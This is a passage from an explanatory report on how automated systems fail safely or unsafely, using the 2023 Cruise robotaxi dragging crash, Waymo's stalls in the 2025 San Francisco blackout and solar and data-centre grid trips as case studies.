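The closest evidence comes from breakdowns of ordinary cars. On some of Britain's "smart" motorways, the former hard shoulder is a permanent traffic lane, so a car that breaks down between emergency refuges may have to stop in traffic. The UK Department for Transport's 2020 review found that collisions between moving and stopped vehicles were more likely on these roads than on motorways with a hard shoulder. Collisions between moving vehicles were less likely, and the review found these roads as safe or safer in most respects.

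This supports the objection, but it does not show how often an automated vehicle would be hit, because an automated car can brake gently with its hazard lights on, while a driver whose engine fails may roll to a halt without warning. Equivalent crash figures for automated fallbacks are hard to find, and the new UN rules may not produce them. In an April 2026 proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE pointed out that the text did not define an unsafe place to stop or require manufacturers to report a vehicle that had stopped in one. It also did not require reports of conflicts with other traffic on the way to a stop.

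Defenders of in-lane stops reply that if a car at 130 km/h can no longer detect what is ahead, even a dangerous stop is better than driving blind. This is convincing for a car that has lost all view of the road or most of its computing power, but much less so for one that has lost a single sensor out of many. Stopping in the lane is a poor choice for that car if it can reach a shoulder.

Regulation 157 partly reflects this by requiring faster systems to be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre. But a car is in good condition when it demonstrates this ability for approval, and the faults that force it to stop can also leave it unable to change lanes. Designers can reduce the problem with spare sensors, a second steering motor and a separate power supply. These bring the vehicle closer to fail-operational but make it more expensive, and they do not help when a single cause disables both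 the original and the spare.

The length of the stop also matters. Suppose a lorry could either wait 30 minutes in its lane for a recovery crew or drive one kilometre to a refuge at 40 km/h, which takes 1.5 minutes. If the refuge is safe, driving on is less risky overall unless each minute of slow driving is more than 20 times as dangerous as a minute of standing still. If a driver on board can take over after two minutes, that threshold falls to 1.3, and stopping at once looks much better.

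A driverless vehicle has nobody on board to move it, so the safety of its stop depends partly on how quickly remote assistance or a recovery crew can respond. A quick response is harder when many vehicles need help at once, as Waymo's did in San Francisco in 2025. Driving on to a better place to stop avoids some of this delay, but the vehicle must first identify what has happened to it. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi pulled over after a collision without doing this correctly.

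## A pull-over that caused injury: Cruise, 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty driverless taxi in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). It used a learned model to predict how other road users would move, but seems to have followed fixed rules to choose what to do after a collision.

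Most of the details come from a report that Cruise (2024) filed with one of its California regulators. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote it for Cruise and GM, and the engineering consultancy Exponent supplied a technical annex. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its analysis is heavily redacted. But the annex gives exact timings, and its main findings about the pull-over are unfavourable to Cruise, which makes them easier to believe.

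### Two collisions and a second movement

The robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side at a green light. A woman was crossing the street ahead of them against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the robotaxi's lane, then paused in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the robotaxi.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
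|---:|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software orders braking and steering |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 30 km/h |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| 5.8 | A monitor detects a mismatch between the wheels |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi stops for good |

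The second movement covered about 20 feet (6 metres) and reached 7.7 mph (12 km/h). The car could have travelled up to 100 feet (30 metres) while its software searched for a place to stop. The woman survived with severe injuries.

Experts disagree about whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that it would have had to order braking the moment she landed in its lane, and concluded that a human driver probably could not have stopped in time. The safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, focuses more on the seconds before. The robotaxi had sped up from about 9 to 22 km/h while she was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be gone when it arrived. The paths it predicted for her and the Nissan also pointed to a collision, but the software did not account for the possibility that the two might hit each other.

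### Why the car moved again

Cruise's collision monitor detected the impact. The software then had to choose between two fallbacks, an emergency stop that would keep the car where it was and an "outermost lane stop" that would move it to the edge of the road. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the choice depended on what the car had hit, which part of the car was involved and how severe the collision seemed.

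The software divided objects into large ones, such as motor vehicles, and vulnerable road users, meaning people outside a vehicle. After the Nissan hit the woman, the robotaxi recognised her as a pedestrian only intermittently. This did not affect its choice of fallback, because the software treated anything it could not identify as a vulnerable road user.

The software misjudged where the car had hit the pedestrian. It inferred the point of impact from her last tracked position, but the lidars had detected only one of her legs, which was raised and bent towards the next lane. The tracking data therefore placed her beside the car, and the software recorded a side impact. Because it ranked this as less severe than a frontal impact, it selected the pull-over.

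A map error also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the pull-over was supposed to take it, but the map showed the edge of that lane in the wrong place, so the software rejected the spot and moved the car to find another. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed still despite the wrong diagnosis.

The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the left side throughout. The software briefly detected her legs after the impact but did not identify or track them. The car finally stopped because a monitor that compared the rotation of the wheels detected a mismatch. Her body was resisting the car's movement, and the software treated the mismatch as a fault in the car. This diagnosis was also wrong, but the fallback for it was to stop. Koopman points out that the software responded to this grade of fault by slowing down gradually, which explains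 why the stop took three seconds.

Exponent found no failed sensor and no software fault that could have contributed to the incident, so a monitor that checked only for broken parts would not have detected a problem.

A system with one fallback, as in the Simplex architecture, only has to detect that something is wrong. Cruise's software had two fallbacks, so it also had to work out what had happened in order to choose between them, and it had to do this just after a crash, with the person too close for its sensors to detect properly. But a more accurate diagnosis would not have made the rule safe, because the rule allowed the car to move after hitting what might be a person if the impact was at the side, and someone hit by the side of a car can also end up under its wheels.

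Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, suggests that the car may have pulled over immediately because Cruise had been criticized for cars that stopped in the road. He notes that San Francisco's emergency services had made dozens of complaints about blocked roads and disrupted emergency scenes. The published part of Cruise's report gives no reason for the pull-over beyond reaching a minimal risk condition.

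### When staying put is worse

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems in November 2023. It told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, that the car would have remained stationary on 2 October with the new version. Cruise did not explain in the filing whether the new software locates impacts better or keeps the car stationary after more kinds of collision. The second change would be more reliable because it would not depend on tracking a person the sensors can barely detect.

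Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that, with the old software, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. If 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day (an invented figure), this rate would mean one such collision every three and a half months to three years.

Staying put has costs too. Let p be the probability that somebody is under the car or against it, M the harm that moving would do to that person, and S the cost of staying when nobody is there. If staying does the person no further harm, moving is better on average only if

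p × M < (1 − p) × S

Suppose, in invented units, that M is 1,000 and the harm from blocking a city lane for a few minutes is 1. The car should then move only if p is below about 0.1%. A car that has just hit what may be a person can hardly estimate p to be that low without checking.

On a motorway, staying in the lane risks another collision at high speed. If S is 100, the threshold rises to about 9%. A car that has scraped a barrier with no pedestrian nearby should therefore pull over if it still can. A car that has just lost track of a pedestrian should probably stay where it is, although the choice is harder because a vehicle that hits it from behind could also injure anyone underneath.

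If the car is stopped on a railway crossing and a train is coming, the formula no longer applies, because staying would probably kill the person under the car as well as any passengers. The car should move even if somebody is certainly under it.

Whether the car should move is less clear when there is a fire. If the car itself is burning, the fire moves with it, and driving delays the passengers' escape. If another vehicle is burning beside it, the passengers can get out of a stopped car, but somebody trapped underneath cannot, so moving may do less harm than staying.

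A sensible rule would be for the car to stay where it is after hitting what may be a person, except in places such as railway crossings. The car can identify those places from its map and location without knowing exactly where the person is. This depends on the map being accurate, and on 2 October it was wrong about the edge of a lane.

### Evidence before moving

Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who might be under the car. A fallback that moves the vehicle needs positive evidence that the way is clear, not just the absence of a detected person, because a crash is likely to put people where the sensors cannot see them.

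Some of that evidence could come from the car's own records. The robotaxi first detected the woman 38 seconds before it hit her and lost track of her only in the last two seconds. If the software had been required to account for everyone it had recently tracked nearby, her absence would have been a reason to stay still. Such a check would cause false alarms, since people also vanish from view when they walk behind a van, but on a city street a false alarm would usually mean a short wait.

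A ten-second pause would also have given Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona a chance to look and intervene. They connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. According to notes from an internal Cruise review, one of them saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and heard the bumps. Koopman recommends such a brief wait, even if it holds up traffic.

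Remote staff can also misjudge a crash. Cruise at first classed this one as minor, based on their description. Remote staff would need clear instructions to check for somebody under the car, and camera views that show the area.

A later incident at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, suggests that the problem was not unique to Cruise. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes a May 2025 collision in San Francisco in which an e-scooter rider hit a stopped, empty robotaxi and fell beside it. The robotaxi started to move, then stopped without touching the rider, according to Carrier Management (2025). Carscoops reports that the software could fail to detect people lying right beside the vehicle when it was stationary or moving very slowly. Zoox's car may have been resuming its trip, but any vehicle needs to check for people close to it before moving off from a standstill.

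### Uber's one-second delay

Uber had made the opposite choice about waiting. On 18 March 2018, one of its automated test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The official account is NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, investigates transport accidents in the US.)

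According to Smart Cities Dive, the system recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that Uber's engineers had added this "action suppression" to prevent extreme manoeuvres after false alarms. The system relied on a safety driver to take over, but she began braking only after the car had hit Herzberg.

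An example with invented figures shows how much a one-second delay in braking can matter. A car travelling at 18 metres per second (65 km/h) is 21.6 metres from a pedestrian, or 1.2 seconds away, and can slow by 7 metres per second every second. If it brakes immediately, it reaches her at about 17 km/h. If it waits one second, only 3.6 metres remain, and it hits her at about 60 km/h. The car also reaches her about 0.7 seconds later if it brakes immediately than if it waits, which may give her time to take another step.

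Uber and Cruise may both have been trying to avoid unnecessary disruption, from sudden braking in Uber's case and blocked roads in Cruise's. Uber delayed braking, which removes energy from the car, when every tenth of a second mattered. Cruise's car was already stationary, so a pause would have had very little downside, but the software waited only a twentieth of a second before adding energy again.

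Braking hard on a false alarm has its own risks. Koopman sees the same trade-off in the half-second Cruise's car took to order hard braking after the woman landed in its lane. One compromise is to brake gently at once, then harder if the next sensor readings confirm the danger.

### The consequences for Cruise

On 3 October, Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked whether the company should ground its fleet until it had a fix. Quinn Emanuel reports that the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided against it because of the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". The fleet kept driving with the same pull-over rule, which Cruise knew had just caused a car to drag somebody along the road. After a much milder incident, Zoox paused all its driverless vehicles and updated the software within a week.

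Cruise also briefed regulators on 3 October. Its staff played or tried to play the full video but did not point out the dragging, and poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to mislead them.

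On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise acknowledged that one of the department's reasons was the company's failure to disclose the second movement. Two days later Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet. Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The injured woman reportedly received a settlement of $8 million to $12 million.

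In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reporting. In November, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report and agreed to a $500,000 fine.

GM announced in December 2024 that it would stop funding the robotaxi service. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business, so the crash was probably only part of the reason. Koopman argues that the failure to disclose the dragging did Cruise more damage than the crash itself.

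## A fleet that stopped together: Waymo in the San Francisco blackout, 2025

Cruise's pull-over was a single car's failure, but a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 left driverless taxis standing at junctions across the city. The taxis belonged to Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Like other driverless vehicles, they rely on learned models, but most of the trouble that evening arose because staff could not keep up with the taxis' requests for help.

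### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

The blackout began with a fire at a substation owned by PG&E, the local electricity company. More than 130,000 customers lost power, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. Many traffic lights stopped working.

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where all drivers stop and then take turns to cross. But a car may also request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the staff send advice but do not take control, and the car then typically proceeds by itself.

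Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses the state's robotaxi services. Traffic lights began failing at about noon, but the cars had no notable problems with them for several hours. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began calling some cars back because its depots had lost power. From about 5 p.m. the cars sent far more requests than usual, answers took longer, and some cars waited for an answer at junctions where the lights were out. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

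The city says the trouble started earlier. According to a San Francisco Standard article reposted by Gaslamp, the main blackout began at 2:30 p.m. and the first complaint about a stalled Waymo came moments later. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, also testified that problems began almost immediately, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Both accounts may be right, since a few cars could have stalled well before the remote staff were overloaded.

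At 5:46 p.m. the mayor, Daniel Lurie, texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Mass Transit (2026) reports that his messages about stalled cars continued for another three hours. Suspending the service stopped new trips but did not clear the streets. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company directed the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. Parking them first made sense because a car driving back through the blackout could stop at every dark junction.

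### What the stops cost

Between noon and 11 p.m. the cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area. The commission counts such a stop as a "stoppage event" if the car cannot proceed without outside help. A total of 829 Waymo cars drove in the area that day, so the average was about two stops per car. Several reports mistook the number of stops for the number of cars and wrote that more than 1,500 cars had stalled.

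The figure also includes stops unrelated to dark traffic lights, such as waits behind other stationary vehicles. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals during the blackout. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one long stop for every four successful crossings.

In more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo counted 62 retrievals, while the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) gives at least 63. Police or fire crews moved at least two of the cars. The 96% figure doesn't account for how long each stop lasted, so a three-minute stop and a forty-minute stop both count as resolved. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

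The most serious effects were on emergency services. According to SFCTA's summary of the hearing, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold. Fast Company later examined hundreds of pages of public records. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of that investigation, reports that the calls took nearly three hours in total, that six Waymos blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf, and that seven blocked a road at Alamo Square. 911 calls rose by 40%, but the blackout would have increased them even without robotaxis.

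### How a small shortage becomes a long wait

An example with invented figures shows how the delays could build up. Suppose ten remote staff each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. On a normal day, 12 requests arrive each minute, and nearly every car gets an answer quickly.

During a blackout, requests rise to 25 a minute and the queue grows by five cars a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last will wait 15 minutes for an answer. After two hours, the wait is 30 minutes. If power returns after the first hour and requests fall back to 12 a minute, the staff still need about 37 minutes to clear the queue.

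In a real fleet the queue would eventually stop growing, because a waiting car sends no new requests. Suppose there are 400 cars and each moving car sends a request every 16 minutes, which gives the same 25 a minute at the start. Once 80 cars are waiting, the other 320 send only 20 requests a minute, and the staff can keep up. The wait levels off at four minutes, but a fifth of the fleet is stopped in the road at any moment. The stopped cars also hold up other traffic, which can create more situations that need remote help.

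Three more staff would have prevented this queue by raising capacity to 26 answers a minute. Cutting requests by just over a fifth would also have prevented it. A pool of staff can therefore look adequate for years and then fail badly once demand slightly exceeds its capacity.

Nobody outside Waymo knows how large the shortage of remote operators was. KQED reports that the company employed 70 of them for about 3,000 cars across the US, or one for every 43 cars. But that figure doesn't show how many were on duty that Saturday evening, and SFCTA says Waymo declined to disclose the ratio of operators to cars at the hearing.

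Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had few cars. It had coped with smaller outages, but its fleet had since grown quickly. Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo was on course for more than 14 million rides that year, over three times as many as the year before. If cars request help at the same rate per mile, tripling the driving roughly triples the number of requests to answer, and a citywide loss of traffic lights adds many more.

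### When asking for help stops being worthwhile

A brief stop to check a confusing junction is reasonable for one car, and almost every Waymo's stop that evening was probably reasonable when considered alone. But the disruption each stop caused depended on how many other cars were requesting checks at the same time.

The earlier formula illustrates this. Suppose, in invented units, that crossing a junction wrongly causes a loss of 1,000 and each minute spent blocking the road causes a loss of 1, whether or not the car needed help. The car should then wait for advice only if the probability of a wrong crossing is above the loss from waiting divided by 1,000. That threshold is about 0.02% for a ten-second wait and 1.5% for a 15-minute wait. A car that estimates the probability at 0.1% should therefore ask for advice on a normal day and drive on during the blackout.

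This example leaves out that the probability of a mistake would also have risen, because dark junctions full of impatient drivers are more dangerous than usual. But a car that always waits for an answer can't weigh that risk against the harm of waiting. Waymo's filing describes cars that wait until remote staff deal with their requests, and it mentions no time limit. A car could instead pull over to the kerb if nobody had answered within a minute, provided it could get there safely. It would still be out of service, but it wouldn't block the junction.

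Emergency crews could not reliably bypass the queue. They could call the hotline to ask a remote operator to get a car moved, but Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests had also delayed its answers on the hotline, so the blackout weakened both the normal fallback and its backup. Patrick Rabbitt of the San Francisco Fire Department said that remote operators sometimes can't move a car even after firefighters get through to them.

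### Fewer requests and faster warnings

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. Its staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more information and reduces the number of requests. At the hearing, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said that cars in such a region don't need to contact remote assistance at dark lights at all (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

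Reducing requests is a better remedy than hiring alone because it takes effect across the whole fleet within minutes and works for any number of cars. But it also removes a human check when junctions are most disorderly. The 7,000 crossings on 20 December are somewhat reassuring because Waymo says they passed without incident, but remote staff may have confirmed some of them, so they do not show how well the new arrangement works by itself. A wrong or outdated regional marking would also affect every car in the region.

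Waymo told the city it had revised its emergency procedures, improved its staffing for large incidents and given hotline staff more training. It also said it was creating a system to deal with the most urgent problems first. In the example above, a car blocking a fire station would wait 15 minutes if staff answered requests in order, but only seconds if they answered its request first. To do that, somebody has to know that the car is blocking a fire station, which is one reason the hotline is important.

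Waymo would not say how many extra staff it had hired. At the hearing, it also would not commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" notices directly into its software, as the fire and emergency departments had recommended. In December, Stanford CIS had urged Waymo to explain what had happened, what it still did not know, and when and how it had carried out each fix. The January filing partly did this, but without the length of the stops or the number of staff on duty, outsiders can't calculate whether the same fleet would cope with another blackout.

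### The safety record and the critics

Waymo's main defence is its overall safety record. It told the hearing that its cars in San Francisco had 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers. It argued in its filing that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the state commission needed to address in its current rule-making.

The crash figure comes from the company, and even if it is correct, it does not measure the harm caused by stopped cars. If a car delays an ambulance for 40 minutes without crashing, the delay does not appear in crash statistics. An average over many millions of miles is also a poor guide to a rare event that affects the whole fleet in one evening. The crash record is still relevant to whether a city should allow robotaxis at all, because fewer serious crashes on ordinary days could outweigh occasional disruption.

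Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who analysed the Cruise crash, told Fast Company that robotaxis impose burdens on other road users that human drivers do not (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymos Are a Huge Drain on Public Resources, Government Data Shows*), though he accepts that the benefits may outweigh those burdens. In a Reuters analysis carried by Cyprus Mail, he called the blackout "a shot across the bow" and said regulators should demand proof that operators can handle an earthquake.

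An earthquake would probably be harder for the fleet than the blackout was. It could damage roads as well as traffic lights, so treating every dark light as a four-way stop would not be enough. It could also disrupt the mobile networks that carry requests for help, in which case extra remote staff would not help.

Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University and once advised the US road-safety regulator, wants federal rules on remote operations. She argues that companies should have backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman both want operators to meet additional permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size.

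Some city officials focused on where the remote staff work. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, a member of the city's governing board, asked why San Francisco should depend on operators in the Philippines during an emergency. Jain replied that the operators' location had made no difference on 20 December. This is plausible for the queue, since an operator in California would have had just as many cars waiting. Local knowledge might help more in deciding which blocked street to clear first.

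### Holiday traffic and a flood

On 4 July 2026 Waymo's cars added to another traffic jam, after fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported that dozens of the cars were stranded in heavy traffic in the Presidio, a large park near the bridge. Waymo said extreme congestion had affected "several" vehicles in the north of the city, and told Gazetteer SF that unplanned road closures had contributed (*Take me Waymo, I’m home*).

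Dark traffic lights were not the problem here, so this did not test the blackout update. According to SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026), a line of Waymos waited behind a disabled one instead of driving round it. Human drivers behind them gradually realised that the Waymos were not moving and overtook them one by one. Waiting behind a stationary car is normally sensible, but when a line of cars runs the same software, the first car's fault can hold up all the others.

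Some cars also ran out of battery power in the jam, and tow trucks had to remove them. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that Waymo's staff and the city took several hours to clear the vehicles. A stationary robotaxi still has to power its computers and sensors, so waiting is a safe state only while the battery lasts. After that, remote assistance can't move the car, and someone has to retrieve it.

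When a storm flooded streets on 18 November 2026, Waymo acted sooner than it had in the blackout. The company said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand. It then paused the service at about 11 a.m. Even so, one car blocked a flooded junction and another broke down elsewhere (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, 2026). Campbell also reports that several cars caused traffic jams (*Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

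Taking cars off the road early leaves fewer that could block traffic and reduces the demand for remote help. In December, Waymo had paused service almost three and a half hours after the main blackout began. The November response looks like an improvement, but storms are forecast, and Waymo would have no such warning of a substation fire or an earthquake.

Relations with emergency crews seem to have improved less. AI Directory, a secondary source, reports that San Francisco officials complained of "backsliding" after earlier progress, and that the head of the fire department said Waymos were frequently blocking fire-station exits. The fleet has kept growing. GSMinfo puts it at more than 4,000 cars in 15 US cities, and says that San Francisco now uses digital boundaries to keep robotaxis away from large events.

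### State rules on stopped robotaxis

California passed its main rules on how robotaxi companies deal with emergency crews, Assembly Bill 1777, in 2024, before the blackout, but the requirements did not take effect until 1 July 2026. KQED reports that companies must staff a phone line on which emergency crews can reach a human operator within 30 seconds. The law also lets emergency officials send a company a digital boundary around an incident, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area.

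The phone rule directly addresses the 53-minute call. It is also fairly easy to meet, because even on 20 December the dispatchers made only 31 calls, far fewer than the cars' own requests. But an operator who picks up in ten seconds still needs a way to prioritize that car over the others, and a recovery crew if it can't drive. The boundary rule can keep more cars from entering a street, but it also can't move a car that is already stuck there.

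California also requires companies to report stops of two minutes or more to the Public Utilities Commission. These reports could show whether stops are becoming more common or lasting longer before another blackout makes it obvious. However, Waymo claims confidentiality for the stoppage data in its quarterly reports and published the December total as a voluntary exception. It has also opposed a fixed response time for passengers' calls to customer support, arguing that companies need flexibility as their fleets grow and their cars become able to handle more situations alone.

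After the blackout, California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it was drafting rules to hold remote drivers to high standards of safety, accountability and responsiveness. Waymo's remote staff advise the car but do not drive it, so a rule that covered only people who steer or brake remotely would not address the queue that formed on 20 December.

Texas, where Waymo also operates, passed Senate Bill 2807 in 2025. The law requires companies to get state authorisation before running driverless vehicles commercially, and to give emergency crews a plan for contacting the company's support staff and removing a vehicle from the road. The state can restrict or suspend the authorisation if a company's vehicles endanger the public. Each vehicle must also be able to reach a minimal risk condition if its driving system fails. This last requirement would have done little in San Francisco, where most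 of the cars could still drive and had stopped to wait for an answer.

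## Equipment that disconnects to protect itself: California 2016 and Virginia 2024

When electrical equipment stops together, it affects everyone on the same grid within seconds, because a grid stores very little energy. Other drivers could still get round many of Waymo's cars when those stopped together. In August 2016, solar plants in California cut their output by about 1,200 megawatts (MW) after a wildfire caused a fault on a power line. In July 2024, data centres in Northern Virginia stopped drawing about 1,500 MW after a part failed on another line. Both times, the equipment followed fixed thresholds and timers, and no learned model was in control.

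### Why a grid cannot simply stop

At every moment, power stations have to supply as much electricity as customers use. Most generate it with heavy rotating machines that turn in step with one another. The speed of these machines sets the frequency of the alternating current, which in North America is normally 60 hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. If customers use more than the power stations supply, the missing energy comes from the machines' rotation, so the machines slow down and the frequency falls. If supply exceeds demand, the frequency rises.

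The speed of the change depends on how much energy the rotating machines hold. Engineers describe this with the inertia constant, which is the number of seconds for which that energy could supply the system's full capacity. Immediately after a sudden loss,

rate of change of frequency = (power imbalance × nominal frequency) ÷ (2 × inertia constant × system capacity)

Suppose a power system has a capacity of 30 gigawatts (GW), a frequency of 60 Hz and an inertia constant of 4 seconds. If it loses 1.5 GW of supply, its frequency starts to fall at (1.5 × 60) ÷ (2 × 4 × 30) = 0.375 Hz per second. If nothing responds, the frequency falls by 0.5 Hz in about 1.3 seconds.

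The formula has a factor of 2 because a rotating machine's energy grows with the square of its speed, so a machine that slows by 1% loses about 2% of its energy. The machines in the example hold 30 × 4 = 120 gigawatt-seconds. Slowing from 60 to 59.5 Hz releases only about 2 gigawatt-seconds, which a shortfall of 1.5 GW uses up in 1.3 seconds.

On a real grid, many power stations automatically raise their output within seconds, and operators keep reserves to cover the largest single loss they expect. If the frequency still falls too far, load shedding cuts off some customers. Solar panels have no rotating machine to slow down, so a grid that relies more on them usually has a lower inertia constant. With a constant of 2 seconds, the invented system's frequency would fall by 0.75 Hz per second, halving the time available to respond.

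Dietterich's advice to remove energy from a failing system works badly on a power grid, because when a solar plant stops, other machines on the grid have to supply the energy it was providing.

### Solar plants that misread the frequency

The Blue Cut fire started in a mountain pass in southern California on the morning of 16 August 2016 and quickly reached an important group of high-voltage lines. The main account is the *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability standards for the continent's main power grids.

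The fire caused 15 faults that day, and the lines' protective equipment cleared them all normally. The worst loss of solar power followed a short circuit between two wires at 11:45 a.m., which lasted 42 milliseconds. Solar plants supplying 1,178 MW stopped or paused, although the fault had not cut any of them off from the grid. The plants belonged to 26 developments and had inverters from ten manufacturers, according to NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbance Analysis* (2018). (An inverter turns the direct current from solar panels into alternating current that matches the grid's.)

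About 700 MW of generation stopped because inverters calculated that the frequency had dropped below 57 Hz, when the lowest frequency on the western grid was actually 59.867 Hz. A fault can make the voltage wave jump forwards or backwards, and an inverter that measures frequency almost instantly can register the jump as a change in frequency.

In a simplified example with invented figures, a fault delays the wave on a 60 Hz grid by 20 degrees, or one eighteenth of a cycle. That cycle appears to take 17.6 milliseconds instead of the normal 16.7. A device that timed only this cycle would measure 56.8 Hz, even though every machine on the grid was still turning at almost its normal speed.

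The inverters needed only 10 milliseconds of such readings to disconnect, or "trip", and then stayed off for about five minutes. Their manufacturers had partly misunderstood a NERC standard, PRC-024-2, which had taken effect eleven weeks earlier. The standard listed an "instantaneous trip" at 57 Hz. NERC meant that generators were allowed to disconnect at that frequency if they needed protection, but the manufacturers thought generators were required to disconnect.

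Another 450 MW or so paused because of low voltage. Many large solar plants had inverters that stopped supplying current when the voltage fell below 90% of normal or rose above 110%. The inverters stayed connected and the voltage recovered almost immediately, but the plants took about two minutes to return to their earlier output. About 100 MW more tripped on a separate protection against excess current, and the manufacturers were still investigating why.

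The grid withstood the loss, and its frequency recovered in about seven minutes. But once the California operator and the local utility, Southern California Edison, knew what to look for, they found eleven such events between August 2016 and May 2017.

NERC's investigators also simulated a fault with solar output near its record. A single fault could expose about 7,200 MW of solar plants to low voltage. If all of them tripped, the frequency would fall to about 59.37 Hz, low enough to start load shedding. NERC considered this highly unlikely because inverters do not generally trip at that voltage. In Edison's simulation of mass tripping, the frequency fell only to 59.62 Hz. The grid avoided load shedding in simulation if the plants only paused and began to recover immediately.

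In response to these findings, one manufacturer and the grid operator agreed that the manufacturer's inverters should wait five seconds before tripping on low frequency and two seconds on high frequency. A false reading caused by a 42-millisecond fault would disappear long before then. They also agreed to halve the restart delay to 150 seconds. NERC recommended that inverters that pause at low voltage return to full output within five seconds.

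Many manufacturers of inverters for large plants had used the 2003 version of IEEE 1547, an engineering standard for small generators on local distribution networks, as the starting point for the old settings. A major concern on those networks was islanding, in which a neighbourhood loses its connection to the main grid but local generators keep its wires live, which can endanger repair crews. Disconnecting quickly is therefore a good response for a few rooftop panels, but a poor one for plants that together supply as much as a large power station. Electrical codes nevertheless required the developers of these large plants to buy inverters certified against tests based on the small-generator standard.

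### Three dips in a minute

In Virginia, the equipment that disconnected was using electricity, so the frequency rose instead of falling. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, an incident review from January 2025, describes the event without naming the state. PJM, which operates the grid there, places it in the utility Dominion's service area.

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrestor, which protects a power line from voltage surges, failed and caused a permanent short circuit. Protective equipment disconnected the line and then tried to reconnect it. Utilities commonly do this because many short circuits, such as those caused by a branch touching a wire, clear by themselves. The equipment at each end of the line made three attempts, and the two ends did not always try at the same time. The short circuit was still there, so nearby customers saw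 six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Each dip lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds and cut the voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal.

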